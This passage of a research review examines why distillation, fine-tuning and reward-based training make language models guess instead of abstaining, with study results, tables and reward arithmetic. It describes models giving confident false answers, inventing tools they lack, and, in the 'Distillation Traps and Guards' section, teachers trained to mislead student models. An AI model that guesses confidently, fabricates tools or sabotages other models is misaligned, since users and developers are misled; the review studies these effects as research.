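Kaplan and colleagues also investigated why new facts do harm, and concluded that they interfere with stored facts about similar things. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names like "Bergadena" (made from Bergamo and Pasadena) and others with random codes for names. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make it place Milan there too. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. With 10,000, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar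 to real ones. If the model were only copying the habit of answering without knowledge, the choice of names should have made little difference.

The result is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that the model copied a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model had been able to answer. A stronger habit of guessing would mainly add wrong answers to questions the model could never answer, and the experiment did not count those.

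*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did test models on obscure subjects and let them refuse. The study started from Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 example conversations written by volunteers. Another model split each example response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model answered each question twice. If its answers did not reliably support a claim, a rewriting model removed that claim from the response, or replaced the whole response with a refusal if too little remained. About 79% of the factual claims were kept.

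Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people and scored the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The average was 34.1% for the model trained on the original responses and 76.4% for the one trained on the rewritten responses. On a second test, about 500 varied people, places and things, the averages were 74.4% and 84.1%. These averages count a refusal as fully supported, and the model trained on rewritten responses refused 252 of the 500 biographies, while the other refused 4. Without the refusals, the biography scores are about 34% and 52%. Training on the rewritten responses therefore made the model more accurate when it answered, partly because it answered less often and probably avoided the more obscure people. It also wrote only about half as many supported claims.

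Some of the rewritten training examples were refusals, so the model might simply have copied those. To test this, Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of the answers' factual claims that the base model knew.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the rest | Varied subjects refused | Supported claims in the rest |
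|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet the model trained on the first set refused to write 214 biographies and the model trained on the last refused 4. The first set pairs known facts with answers and facts unknown to the model with refusals, so the model can learn to refuse when the facts are unknown. The other sets break this connection by also including confident answers about unknown facts. This is the best evidence that unknown facts in training make a model guess more often, as well as damaging its existing knowledge. Most of the harm was already present when half of the claims were unknown. The three sets also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer, and Becker and colleagues tested only one base model.

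None of these experiments used reasoning traces. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. One question is about which field a person's subject belongs to. For a man who studied dentistry, the training answer states his subject, then that dentistry belongs to medicine, and then gives medicine as the field. This has the same structure as the example about the composer. Dang and colleagues taught the model facts about some of the people in advance and left the others unknown.

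When Dang and colleagues used unknown people for just one of the twelve kinds of reasoning question, the model's average accuracy fell in all six groups of test questions, including real-world questions unrelated to the invented people. Accuracy fell more on direct factual questions than on the other reasoning questions. So a model can learn to make factual errors from reasoning text in which every step is correct. However, these traces were only a few sentences long, and most of the experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A trace from DeepSeek-R1 can be thousands of words long and includes many checks and corrections, which might reduce or increase the effect.

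### Losing the ability to abstain without learning new facts

The best evidence that student models copy their teacher's manner of answering comes from two comparisons Kirichenko and colleagues made on AbstentionBench. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Neither student's reasoning training used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used only fine-tuning for its distilled models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the first version of s1.1 by fine-tuning on 1,000 questions, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1, which uses traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead.

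Across the two pairs, abstention on questions that call for it fell by 24% on average. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, the distilled models' strongest subjects. Kirichenko and colleagues had made many of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. On the intact problems, s1.1 was more accurate than the original Qwen model, so the training had worked as intended. When information was missing, the distilled models often invented it and solved the resulting problem.

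Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they judged the students' reasoning traces along with the final answers than when they judged the final answers alone. The students often expressed doubt in the trace and then gave a definite answer anyway, as one would expect of models whose training traces all ended in definite answers. Separately, the length of the reasoning also affects s1.1's abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their automated judge against people only on responses from two ordinary chatbots, so its verdicts may be less reliable on reasoning models.

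Unknown facts in the traces probably don't explain why s1.1 changed, because a thousand examples, many of them mathematical, can't introduce many new names and dates. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that such a small set is enough because the pretrained model already has a latent ability to reason, which the examples only bring out. Forgetting facts would also be a poor explanation, because no stored fact can supply a number deleted from a problem.

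Small training sets can still do harm. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training on 1,000 invented places with lifelike names lowered accuracy on real places by several points. Dang and colleagues found that even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same type. But mathematics problems contain few names of people and places, and s1.1 is about 20 times larger than the model Kaplan and colleagues tested.

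A broader version of the first mechanism is harder to rule out. Muennighoff and colleagues chose difficult problems, so the traces probably contain steps that the student could not have found on its own. Training may have taught it to write down promising steps without being able to tell whether they are justified. That habit could easily extend to inventing a missing number. Researchers could test this with Becker and colleagues' method by removing both the facts that the student can't recall and the steps that it can't derive.

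The comparison also lacks a control for fine-tuning in general. An instruct model has learned from examples when to abstain, and further training on almost any data without such examples might weaken that ability. Gao and colleagues' models completely stopped abstaining after fine-tuning on short factual answers that contained no reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at each stage of training and found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing information. They suggest that the training data contained too few questions of that kind. Reasoning traces may therefore be one of many kinds of training data that teach a model to answer when it should abstain.

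### How skills and facts pass from teacher to student

Distillation might reduce hallucination by raising accuracy if a student could absorb its teacher's knowledge along with its reasoning. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, measured how much of each the student learns from on-policy distillation, a newer method that developers have used for Gemini and Qwen models. The student writes its own answer to each question, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

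Tang and Yang needed facts that a model could only memorize, not work out by reasoning, so they made 25 tables that each assign a random digit to every pair of digits. The skill was combining seven look-ups, either in a simple chain, where each step uses the previous result, or in a branching calculation, where the model has to work out separate parts, keep the intermediate results and combine them in the right order.

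The student began with 20 of the tables and could do chains but not branching calculations. Tang and Yang trained three copies of it as teachers. One learned the five missing tables, one learned branching calculations, and one learned both. The fourth teacher was an unchanged copy of the student, which completed a two-by-two design. They repeated the experiment with four models that had between 0.6 and 7 billion parameters.

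Students learned a teacher's extra skill well but picked up few of its extra facts. Students of the teacher with the extra skill solved 79.1% of branching calculations with structures that neither teacher nor student had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students of the unchanged teacher. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those tables and 0.5% of chains that used them throughout.

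The reason lies in how training measures the difference between the two models' predictions. Write T(x) for the probability that the teacher gives to token x, and S(x) for the student's. There are two common measures, both called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = Σ T(x) log [T(x) / S(x)]

reverse KL = Σ S(x) log [S(x) / T(x)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely.

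Suppose the correct digit is 8. The teacher gives it a probability of 0.98 and gives 0.01 to each of two wrong digits. The student gives 0.001 to the 8 and splits the rest almost equally between the wrong digits. Forward KL then pushes up the student's score for the 8 about 90 times as strongly as reverse KL does, because reverse KL puts almost no weight on a token to which the student gives very little probability. The correct token also has very low probability when the student lacks a fact, whereas in a branching calculation the student often already gives some probability to the right next step.

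Tang and Yang's results fit this explanation. When they replaced the standard method's reverse KL with forward KL, accuracy on the missing tables rose from 11.0% to 54.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% in Gemma-2-2B. These results were almost the same whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's.

The standard method also failed to pass on real facts to the student. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, after which it answered 84.6% of them correctly. The student scored 11.3% before distillation and 9.6% after. A second student, distilled from a mathematics teacher, improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on new competition problems.

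Ordinary fine-tuning on traces, which produced s1.1 and the R1-distilled models, works like minimizing forward KL. Each token appears in the teacher's text about as often as the probability the teacher assigns it, and the student is trained to predict that text. The student can therefore learn new facts from the traces, but it can also suffer the damage that new facts cause. On-policy distillation with reverse KL should largely avoid that damage, but it makes the student better at using facts without teaching it the facts it lacks.

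In Tang and Yang's experiment, on chains that used the missing tables, the student set out every step in the right format and passed each result correctly to the next step, but most of the values it looked up were wrong. Someone reading the trace would see nothing wrong. But the student had learned this format before distillation, and the researchers never gave it a chance to abstain. The experiment shows that skill can pass from teacher to student without knowledge, but it can't show whether distillation makes a model guess more.

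### Can a student inherit its teacher's overconfidence?

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training on a teacher's reasoning traces can make a student worse, even when the teacher answers well. To help companies prevent others from copying their models, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make teachers that still answered well but misled their students. The students did far worse than before. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a test of common-sense questions fell from 74% to 26%, while its teacher scored 84%.

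Zhan and colleagues then examined questions that the students had answered correctly before distillation and wrongly after it. On factual questions, the students often wrote fluent, confident and false answers. The researchers think this happens because reinforcement learning rewards the teachers for guessing, and the students copy the resulting overconfidence.

Zhan and colleagues' experiment did not test this hypothesis. They deliberately made these teachers harmful, and the students also repeated themselves, changed correct answers to wrong ones and drifted from the required format. A general breakdown in the students could produce false answers without any inherited overconfidence. The researchers also didn't measure abstention or include a teacher without reinforcement learning for comparison.

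Their measurements of unaltered teachers are more informative. They had a student write several answers to each question and checked which ones the teacher's probabilities favoured. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the training signal favoured a wrong answer over a right one for 66% of the questions in a difficult test of graduate-level knowledge. The figure was 60% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and below 40% for both teachers on mathematics. A teacher can therefore push its student towards false answers, especially on questions that depend on knowledge, and using a larger teacher doesn't necessarily reduce that risk.

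Both distilled students tested on AbstentionBench learned from R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for correct final answers. If that training made R1 less likely to abstain, the students could have picked up the same tendency from its traces, which makes it harder to say what caused their drop in abstention. The results show that a student can lose some of its ability to abstain without reinforcement learning of its own, but not that this would happen if no model in the chain had had any.

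A simpler explanation may be the way the developer selects traces. If the developer keeps only traces with correct answers, the student sees no abstentions, even if the teacher often abstains. A teacher trained without reinforcement learning would then have the same effect.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need two equally skilled teachers made from the same base model, one with reinforcement learning and one without. The experimenter would keep only questions that both teachers answered correctly with traces of similar length, then train copies of one instruct model on different training sets. The copies and the original instruct model would then answer the same factual and unanswerable questions.

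| Comparison | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the reinforcement-learning teacher against student of the other teacher | The first guesses more | The traces pass on habits from reinforcement learning |
| Both students against the original model | Both guess more, by the same amount | Traces that always end in an answer are enough |
| Full traces against traces without facts the student lacks | Full traces cause more guessing | Unknown facts contribute |
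| Reasoning traces against short answers to the same questions | Both cause equal guessing | The reasoning itself is not to blame |

Training the students would take little compute, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to make s1. It would be harder to find a comparable teacher trained without reinforcement learning, because the strongest reasoning models owe much of their skill to it. Solutions written by people could replace that teacher's traces, but they are usually much shorter and contain fewer false starts, so the two sets of traces would differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Alternatively, both teachers could be trained with reinforcement learning, with only one rewarded for abstaining on questions it can't answer. This would show whether a teacher's way of handling uncertainty passes to the student through traces that contain no abstentions.

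## Does reinforcement learning teach models to guess instead of abstain?

A reward for correct final answers, like the one DeepSeek used for R1, favors guessing over abstaining because a guess has some chance of earning the reward and abstaining has none. But developers apply this reward mostly to mathematics and code, so only experiments can show whether it also makes a model guess more about people and places.

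### Why guessing pays

Suppose a program gives a model 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average:

expected reward for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing earns more on average whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. On SimpleQA, about one in 25 of o4-mini's additional guesses seems to have been right. Under this reward, those guesses would earn an average of 0.04 points each, with no penalty for the 24 wrong answers.

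Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, mainly about benchmarks, in the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. Most benchmarks score only accuracy, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that guesses. The same argument applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score directly changes the model's weights.

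DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question. One is correct, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65. The other seven each get about −0.38, so training discourages abstaining as much as answering falsely.

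| Response | Number | Advantage if a wrong answer earns 0 | Advantage if a wrong answer earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Total for the five guesses | | +1.13 | −1.62 |
| Total for the three abstentions | | −1.13 | +1.62 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, training on this group makes the model more likely to guess, even though four of its five guesses were wrong. The last column shows the same responses when each wrong answer loses a point. Abstaining then has a positive advantage, and the guesses together have a negative one.

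Only some questions create this pressure. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a question that the model never answers correctly has no effect. Training also can't directly discourage a response that the model never writes. A model probably seldom says "I don't know" to an ordinary mathematics problem, so there would be few abstentions to discourage. To reduce abstention on other subjects, mathematics training would have to strengthen something more general, such as a habit of always ending with an answer.

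### Does the habit spread beyond mathematics?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: two base models from the Qwen2.5 family and two instruct models. They tested each model before and after training, which holds the starting model and its size fixed. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

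The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. The first set was 600 math word problems from UMWP. The second was 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. The third was 246 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini made these unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and people then checked them.

Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Of the twelve refusal rates after training, nine were 2% or lower and the highest was 16%. Refusals fell on SelfAware even though the training included no factual questions, which shows that reinforcement learning on mathematics can reduce abstention on an unrelated subject.

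The drop was large in relative terms, but the models rarely abstained to begin with. Shi and colleagues put their average refusal rates at the start of training between 0 and 20%, even though the questions included an instruction to put "I don't know" in a box if the model did not know the answer. The score counts only that exact phrase, so a model that explained why a problem was unsolvable would have got no credit. Training that rewards boxed answers might make such explanations rarer or only change where the model writes them, and we can't tell which from the score.

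SelfAware has the same limitation as AbstentionBench. A model can recognize an unanswerable question without being able to tell whether it remembers a particular fact, so the result may not carry over to PersonQA.

Yin and colleagues found a similar effect of mathematics training on tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and regularly repeated their test for invented tools during training. The model invented tools more often as its mathematics improved, although the training didn't involve tools. The same happened when they gave it only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

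Training on tool use itself had a much larger effect. When no tool was available, the share of responses with an invented tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When only an irrelevant tool was available, the share that misused it or invented another rose from 54.7% to 100%. A general decline in instruction following doesn't explain this, because the model's scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than three points. Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the 90.2% rate only to 87.5%.

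A model that claims to have a clock and then reports the time is making a mistake similar to misremembering a fact, although what it invents is a tool. Training increased unfounded answers both with Shi and colleagues' prompts, which invited the model to admit ignorance, and with Yin and colleagues' basic prompt, which didn't mention it. Neither study measured how often a model abstains on ordinary factual questions that it can't answer, and neither trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

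### What happens at each stage of training?

Tülu 3 makes it possible to test larger models trained with a developer's full process. Kirichenko and colleagues ran AbstentionBench on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions saved after each training stage, and on the Llama 3.1 base models they were trained from. OLMo 3, a later family of open models, also has versions saved after the same stages, and Becker and colleagues repeated their test of 500 biographies on the 7-billion-parameter model.

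| Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B: unanswerable questions on which it abstained | 44% | 43% | 53% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B: unanswerable questions on which it abstained | 49% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 7B: biographies it refused to write | Not reported | 2% | 40% | 46% |
| Tülu 3 8B: factual questions answered wrongly with high confidence | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

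In Tülu 3, preference training raised abstention by about ten percentage points at both model sizes, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by one or two. Kirichenko and colleagues are right that this last stage made abstention worse, but only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta made from the same base model, abstained on 66% of the questions, 15 points more than the finished Tülu 3 8B, so the rest of a developer's training can evidently affect abstention far more than this one stage. The sharp fall in abstention on questions with missing information also came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

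Reinforcement learning may have had little effect on abstention in Tülu 3 because it had little effect overall. Average accuracy on the benchmark's answerable questions rose from 74% to 75% in the smaller model and stayed at 79% in the larger one. Tülu 3 is also not a reasoning model like o3. Training for much longer on mathematics, with long reasoning traces, might reduce abstention more.

OLMo 3, by contrast, abstained slightly more often on obscure people after reinforcement learning, and the claims it made about other people became more reliable. It refused to write 9 biographies after fine-tuning, 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning. In the biographies it did write, Wikipedia supported 30.7% of the claims after fine-tuning, 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning.

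Too little reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation for this result. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's developers used about 105,000 prompts in that stage and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The difference from Tülu 3 may come from the tests, because a model can learn to refuse to write about unfamiliar people without learning to notice that a question is missing a number. It could also come from the training problems and rewards, since Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used mathematics and instructions that a program can check. Nobody has tested the two families on the same questions.

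OLMo 3's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model in separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and general tasks, and released the resulting models. Testing those four models on obscure facts, with abstentions counted separately, would help show whether the subject of the training affects whether models guess or abstain.

The last row of the table, from Huang and colleagues, counts wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The share of questions that Tülu 3 answered this way rose with each stage of training. Confident correct answers also rose, from 6.5% of questions in the base model to 21.3% after preference training and 24.6% after reinforcement learning. About three in four of the confident answers added by reinforcement learning were therefore correct.

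High confidence became a less reliable sign of a correct answer as training progressed. About 4% of the base model's highly confident answers were wrong, compared with 12% after preference training and 13% after reinforcement learning, so most of the deterioration came before reinforcement learning began. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Huang and colleagues' tables are inconsistent. One lists 38 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and another lists 63, on what should be the same questions.

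### Why confidence rises

A model needs some sign of doubt to abstain when it is unsure, and training might weaken that sign even if the model rarely abstained before. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, during GRPO training on the same collection of mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues used. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

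The model also became almost equally confident in all its responses, with the variance of its confidence falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with a version of the expected calibration error that counts only the gaps where confidence is higher than accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but a confidence of 0.88 would be extraordinarily high for a long solution, so the figure may cover only part of the response or be an average over its words.

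A model's confidence can rise on all its answers and still help separate the right ones from the wrong ones. If a model gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 97%, it is overconfident in the wrong answers, but the gap still distinguishes them. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found something similar in a model trained with reinforcement learning. The model's confidence before reasoning was poorly calibrated, but of the training methods compared, reinforcement learning produced the confidence in completed traces that best indicated which answers to keep. Information about likely errors can therefore survive the training, though the model may not use it to abstain.

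Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of the rise. The reward depends on the total probability that a model gives to correct responses, so a model can earn the maximum by putting all its probability on one of them. A model that spreads its probability over ten correct responses earns exactly as much, so the reward allows extreme confidence but does not require it. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that every optimal solution puts all the probability on a single response unless the training also rewards variety. The rest of the explanation must lie in the training process, in which each success makes the response that produced it more probable.

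Li and Ng approach the problem through three theorems about rewards of 1 and 0. Their first theorem concerns the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change the weights. They show that its variance is proportional to

p(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of producing a correct answer. They conclude that the variance is extremely high when p is small, which makes training unstable. But p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.0099. What grows as p shrinks is the variation relative to the average gradient:

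standard deviation / mean = √((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Li and Ng note in their proof that the variance is high relative to the mean, but they leave this out of the theorem. The correct version implies that a model learns slowly and erratically from questions it rarely gets right, not that it will start making up answers to them.

According to the second theorem, a model has to keep its responses varied to find rare correct answers, and that variety increases the risk of hallucination. The proof assumes that the model must explore this way and does not show that training makes it do so. The measurements suggest that training makes responses less varied. In Huang and colleagues' data, the entropy of Tülu 3's first word, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible words, fell from 2.15 to 1.94 during reinforcement learning.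 Ma and colleagues' model also became more certain as training went on.

The third theorem is sound, but it shows only how an existing error can survive training. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it always earns 0, so training has no signal to correct it. By the same reasoning, a model that always says "I don't know" would also earn 0 every time and never change, so the theorem gives no reason to expect wrong answers rather than abstention.

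Unlike the three theorems, the comparison between p and 0 treats abstention as a separate response, and it explains the fall in refusals more directly.

### Is reinforcement learning to blame, or its reward?

Gao and colleagues' experiment on factual questions is the clearest evidence, because the copies of the model they trained by reinforcement learning differed only in their reward. The copies stopped abstaining when wrong answers carried no penalty, but abstained often when each wrong answer lost a point. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone also eliminated abstention, so reinforcement learning is neither necessary nor sufficient to eliminate it.

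A penalty works by setting a threshold. If a wrong answer costs λ points, guessing earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, and abstaining still earns 0. Guessing then pays only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

He, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a training method called TruthRL sets λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so a model should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 3 would raise that threshold to 75%, and removing the penalty would lower it to zero.

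Gao and colleagues used the same three values, and their results fit the prediction. After this training, about 75% of Llama's attempted answers and 70% of Qwen's were correct, above the 50% threshold. But the share of all questions that each model answered correctly was over 20 percentage points lower than after training without a penalty. Some of the lost correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but the models probably also withheld answers that they knew.

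A developer can get the same effect by giving part of a point for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If an abstention earns *a* points and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing earns more on average when *p*, the chance of being correct, is greater than *a*. Under GRPO, giving half a point for abstaining is equivalent to TruthRL's reward, because doubling every reward and subtracting one leaves the advantages unchanged. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the abstention reward and found that it controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination. A moderate reward could cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

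Shi and colleagues changed the training problems as well as the reward. They replaced 10% of the mathematics problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training and after training on this mixture.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
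| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

The three larger models learned to refuse under the same algorithm that had almost eliminated refusals, and this carried over from mathematics to factual questions. The smallest model barely changed on either mathematics test, but it also learned to refuse when Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems to 30%. It then refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on ordinary mathematics stayed about the same.

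A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have a 100% refusal rate on SelfAware, so a rate of 99% could reflect a general reluctance to answer factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize unanswerable factual questions, but their results can't distinguish between these explanations because all of their answerable tests were in mathematics.

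The reward makes some indiscriminate refusal likely. Suppose a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable and knows only that a share u of them are. Abstaining earns u on average, and attempting the problem earns (1 − u) × p, where p is the model's chance of solving it if it has a solution. Abstaining pays more when

p < u / (1 − u)

With 10% unanswerable problems, a model that can't tell them from ordinary ones should give up whenever its chance of success is below 11%. With 30%, the threshold rises to 43%, and with 50%, the model should always give up. The models could evidently tell the problems apart to some extent, because they kept solving ordinary ones. But with 10% unanswerable problems, accuracy fell most on hard problems. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 55% to 47% on a set of 40 competition problems and stayed at 70% on the larger MATH-500 set. With 50% unanswerable problems, its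 average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

Errors in the training problems could have added to this. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the problems that o3-mini had altered and judged 87% of the alterations correct. Training on the rest may have rewarded the model for refusing problems it could have solved.

The reward doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool tasks with the same reward and algorithm. One copy had to reason before using a tool, and the other used the tool directly. The rate of invented tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2% with reasoning but only to 41.4% without it. They conclude that the increase is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general.

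A weakness of this comparison is that the copy without reasoning also learned much less. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while the copy with reasoning reached 0.45. Training changed the behavior of the copy with reasoning far more, which could account for some of its additional errors. The experiment still shows that the same reward can have very different effects depending on how the model arrives at its response.

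### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but makes it report how sure it is. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) scores the answer and the stated confidence together. If c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (c − y)²

Under RLCR, a model loses 0.81 points for a wrong answer if it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.01 points if it states 0.1. It earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. Guessing still loses nothing on average if the model admits that it is guessing, so RLCR discourages false confidence rather than wrong answers. Whoever uses the answers then has to decide which ones to discard.

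Researchers disagree about whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics tests, using Qwen3-8B, and found that RLCR was better calibrated but about four points less accurate. He and colleagues found hardly any loss across eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 57.4% of the questions correctly after RLCR and 58.2% after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.2% and 64.0%.

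He and colleagues also trained one model to follow a confidence target in the prompt, such as answering only if at least 80% sure. Kalai and colleagues had proposed such targets as a fairer way to score benchmarks. For a target t, the model loses t / (1 − t) points for an error, so guessing raises its expected score only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. An earlier attempt to train models this way failed because they abstained equally often whatever the target.

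He and colleagues traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When a group contains only correct and wrong answers, raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 point to 9 widens the gap between their rewards but increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the advantages don't change. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Raising the penalty may therefore do little to reduce hallucinations.

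They removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep very large penalties from dominating training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

The results on factual recall are weaker. The table shows scores averaged over confidence targets from 0 to 90%. At each target t, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0, so a negative score is worse than abstaining on every question. For RLCR, He and colleagues discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below the target. SimpleQA Verified is a revised version of SimpleQA.

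| Test and model size | Reward of 1 or 0 | RLCR | Targets in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, 4B | −0.173 | −0.004 | −0.048 |
| AA-Omniscience, 30B | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified, 4B | −0.213 | −0.094 | −0.107 |
| SimpleQA Verified, 30B | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

The targets improved the scores at both sizes, while RLCR helped the smaller model much more than the larger one, but every score was negative. He et al. had trained the models on equal numbers of mathematics problems and questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts. The caution learned from this training only partly carried over to the obscure facts in SimpleQA Verified, where it was most needed because the models could correctly answer fewer than one question in ten.

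The first column also shows that a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't always eliminate abstention. The 4-billion-parameter model could answer about 5% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, so it would have scored about −0.40 if it had attempted every question at every target. It actually scored −0.213, so it must still have abstained on many of them. Gao and colleagues' models, however, stopped abstaining altogether after training with the same kind of reward. The incentive to guess was the same in both experiments, but its effect seems to depend on the model, the training questions and the prompt.

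## Does reinforcement learning erase facts or make them easier to reach?

Most of the released models trained with reinforcement learning alone answered fewer trivia questions correctly than their base models. If the training erased facts, it would increase hallucination beyond the effect of rewarding guesses, because the model would have more questions to guess on. But a model can also give a wrong answer while its weights still encode the right one.

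### Telling a lost fact from one that is hard to retrieve

A test with a single attempt per question may record a wrong answer for at least three reasons. The model may have lost the fact, meaning its weights no longer encode it. Retrieval may fail, meaning the weights encode the fact but the model almost never produces it when asked. Or retrieval may be unreliable, meaning the model gives the right answer on some attempts and a wrong one on others.

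Repeated sampling helps to tell these cases apart. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and draws one of them, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a question has a probability p of being right, the chance of success within k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

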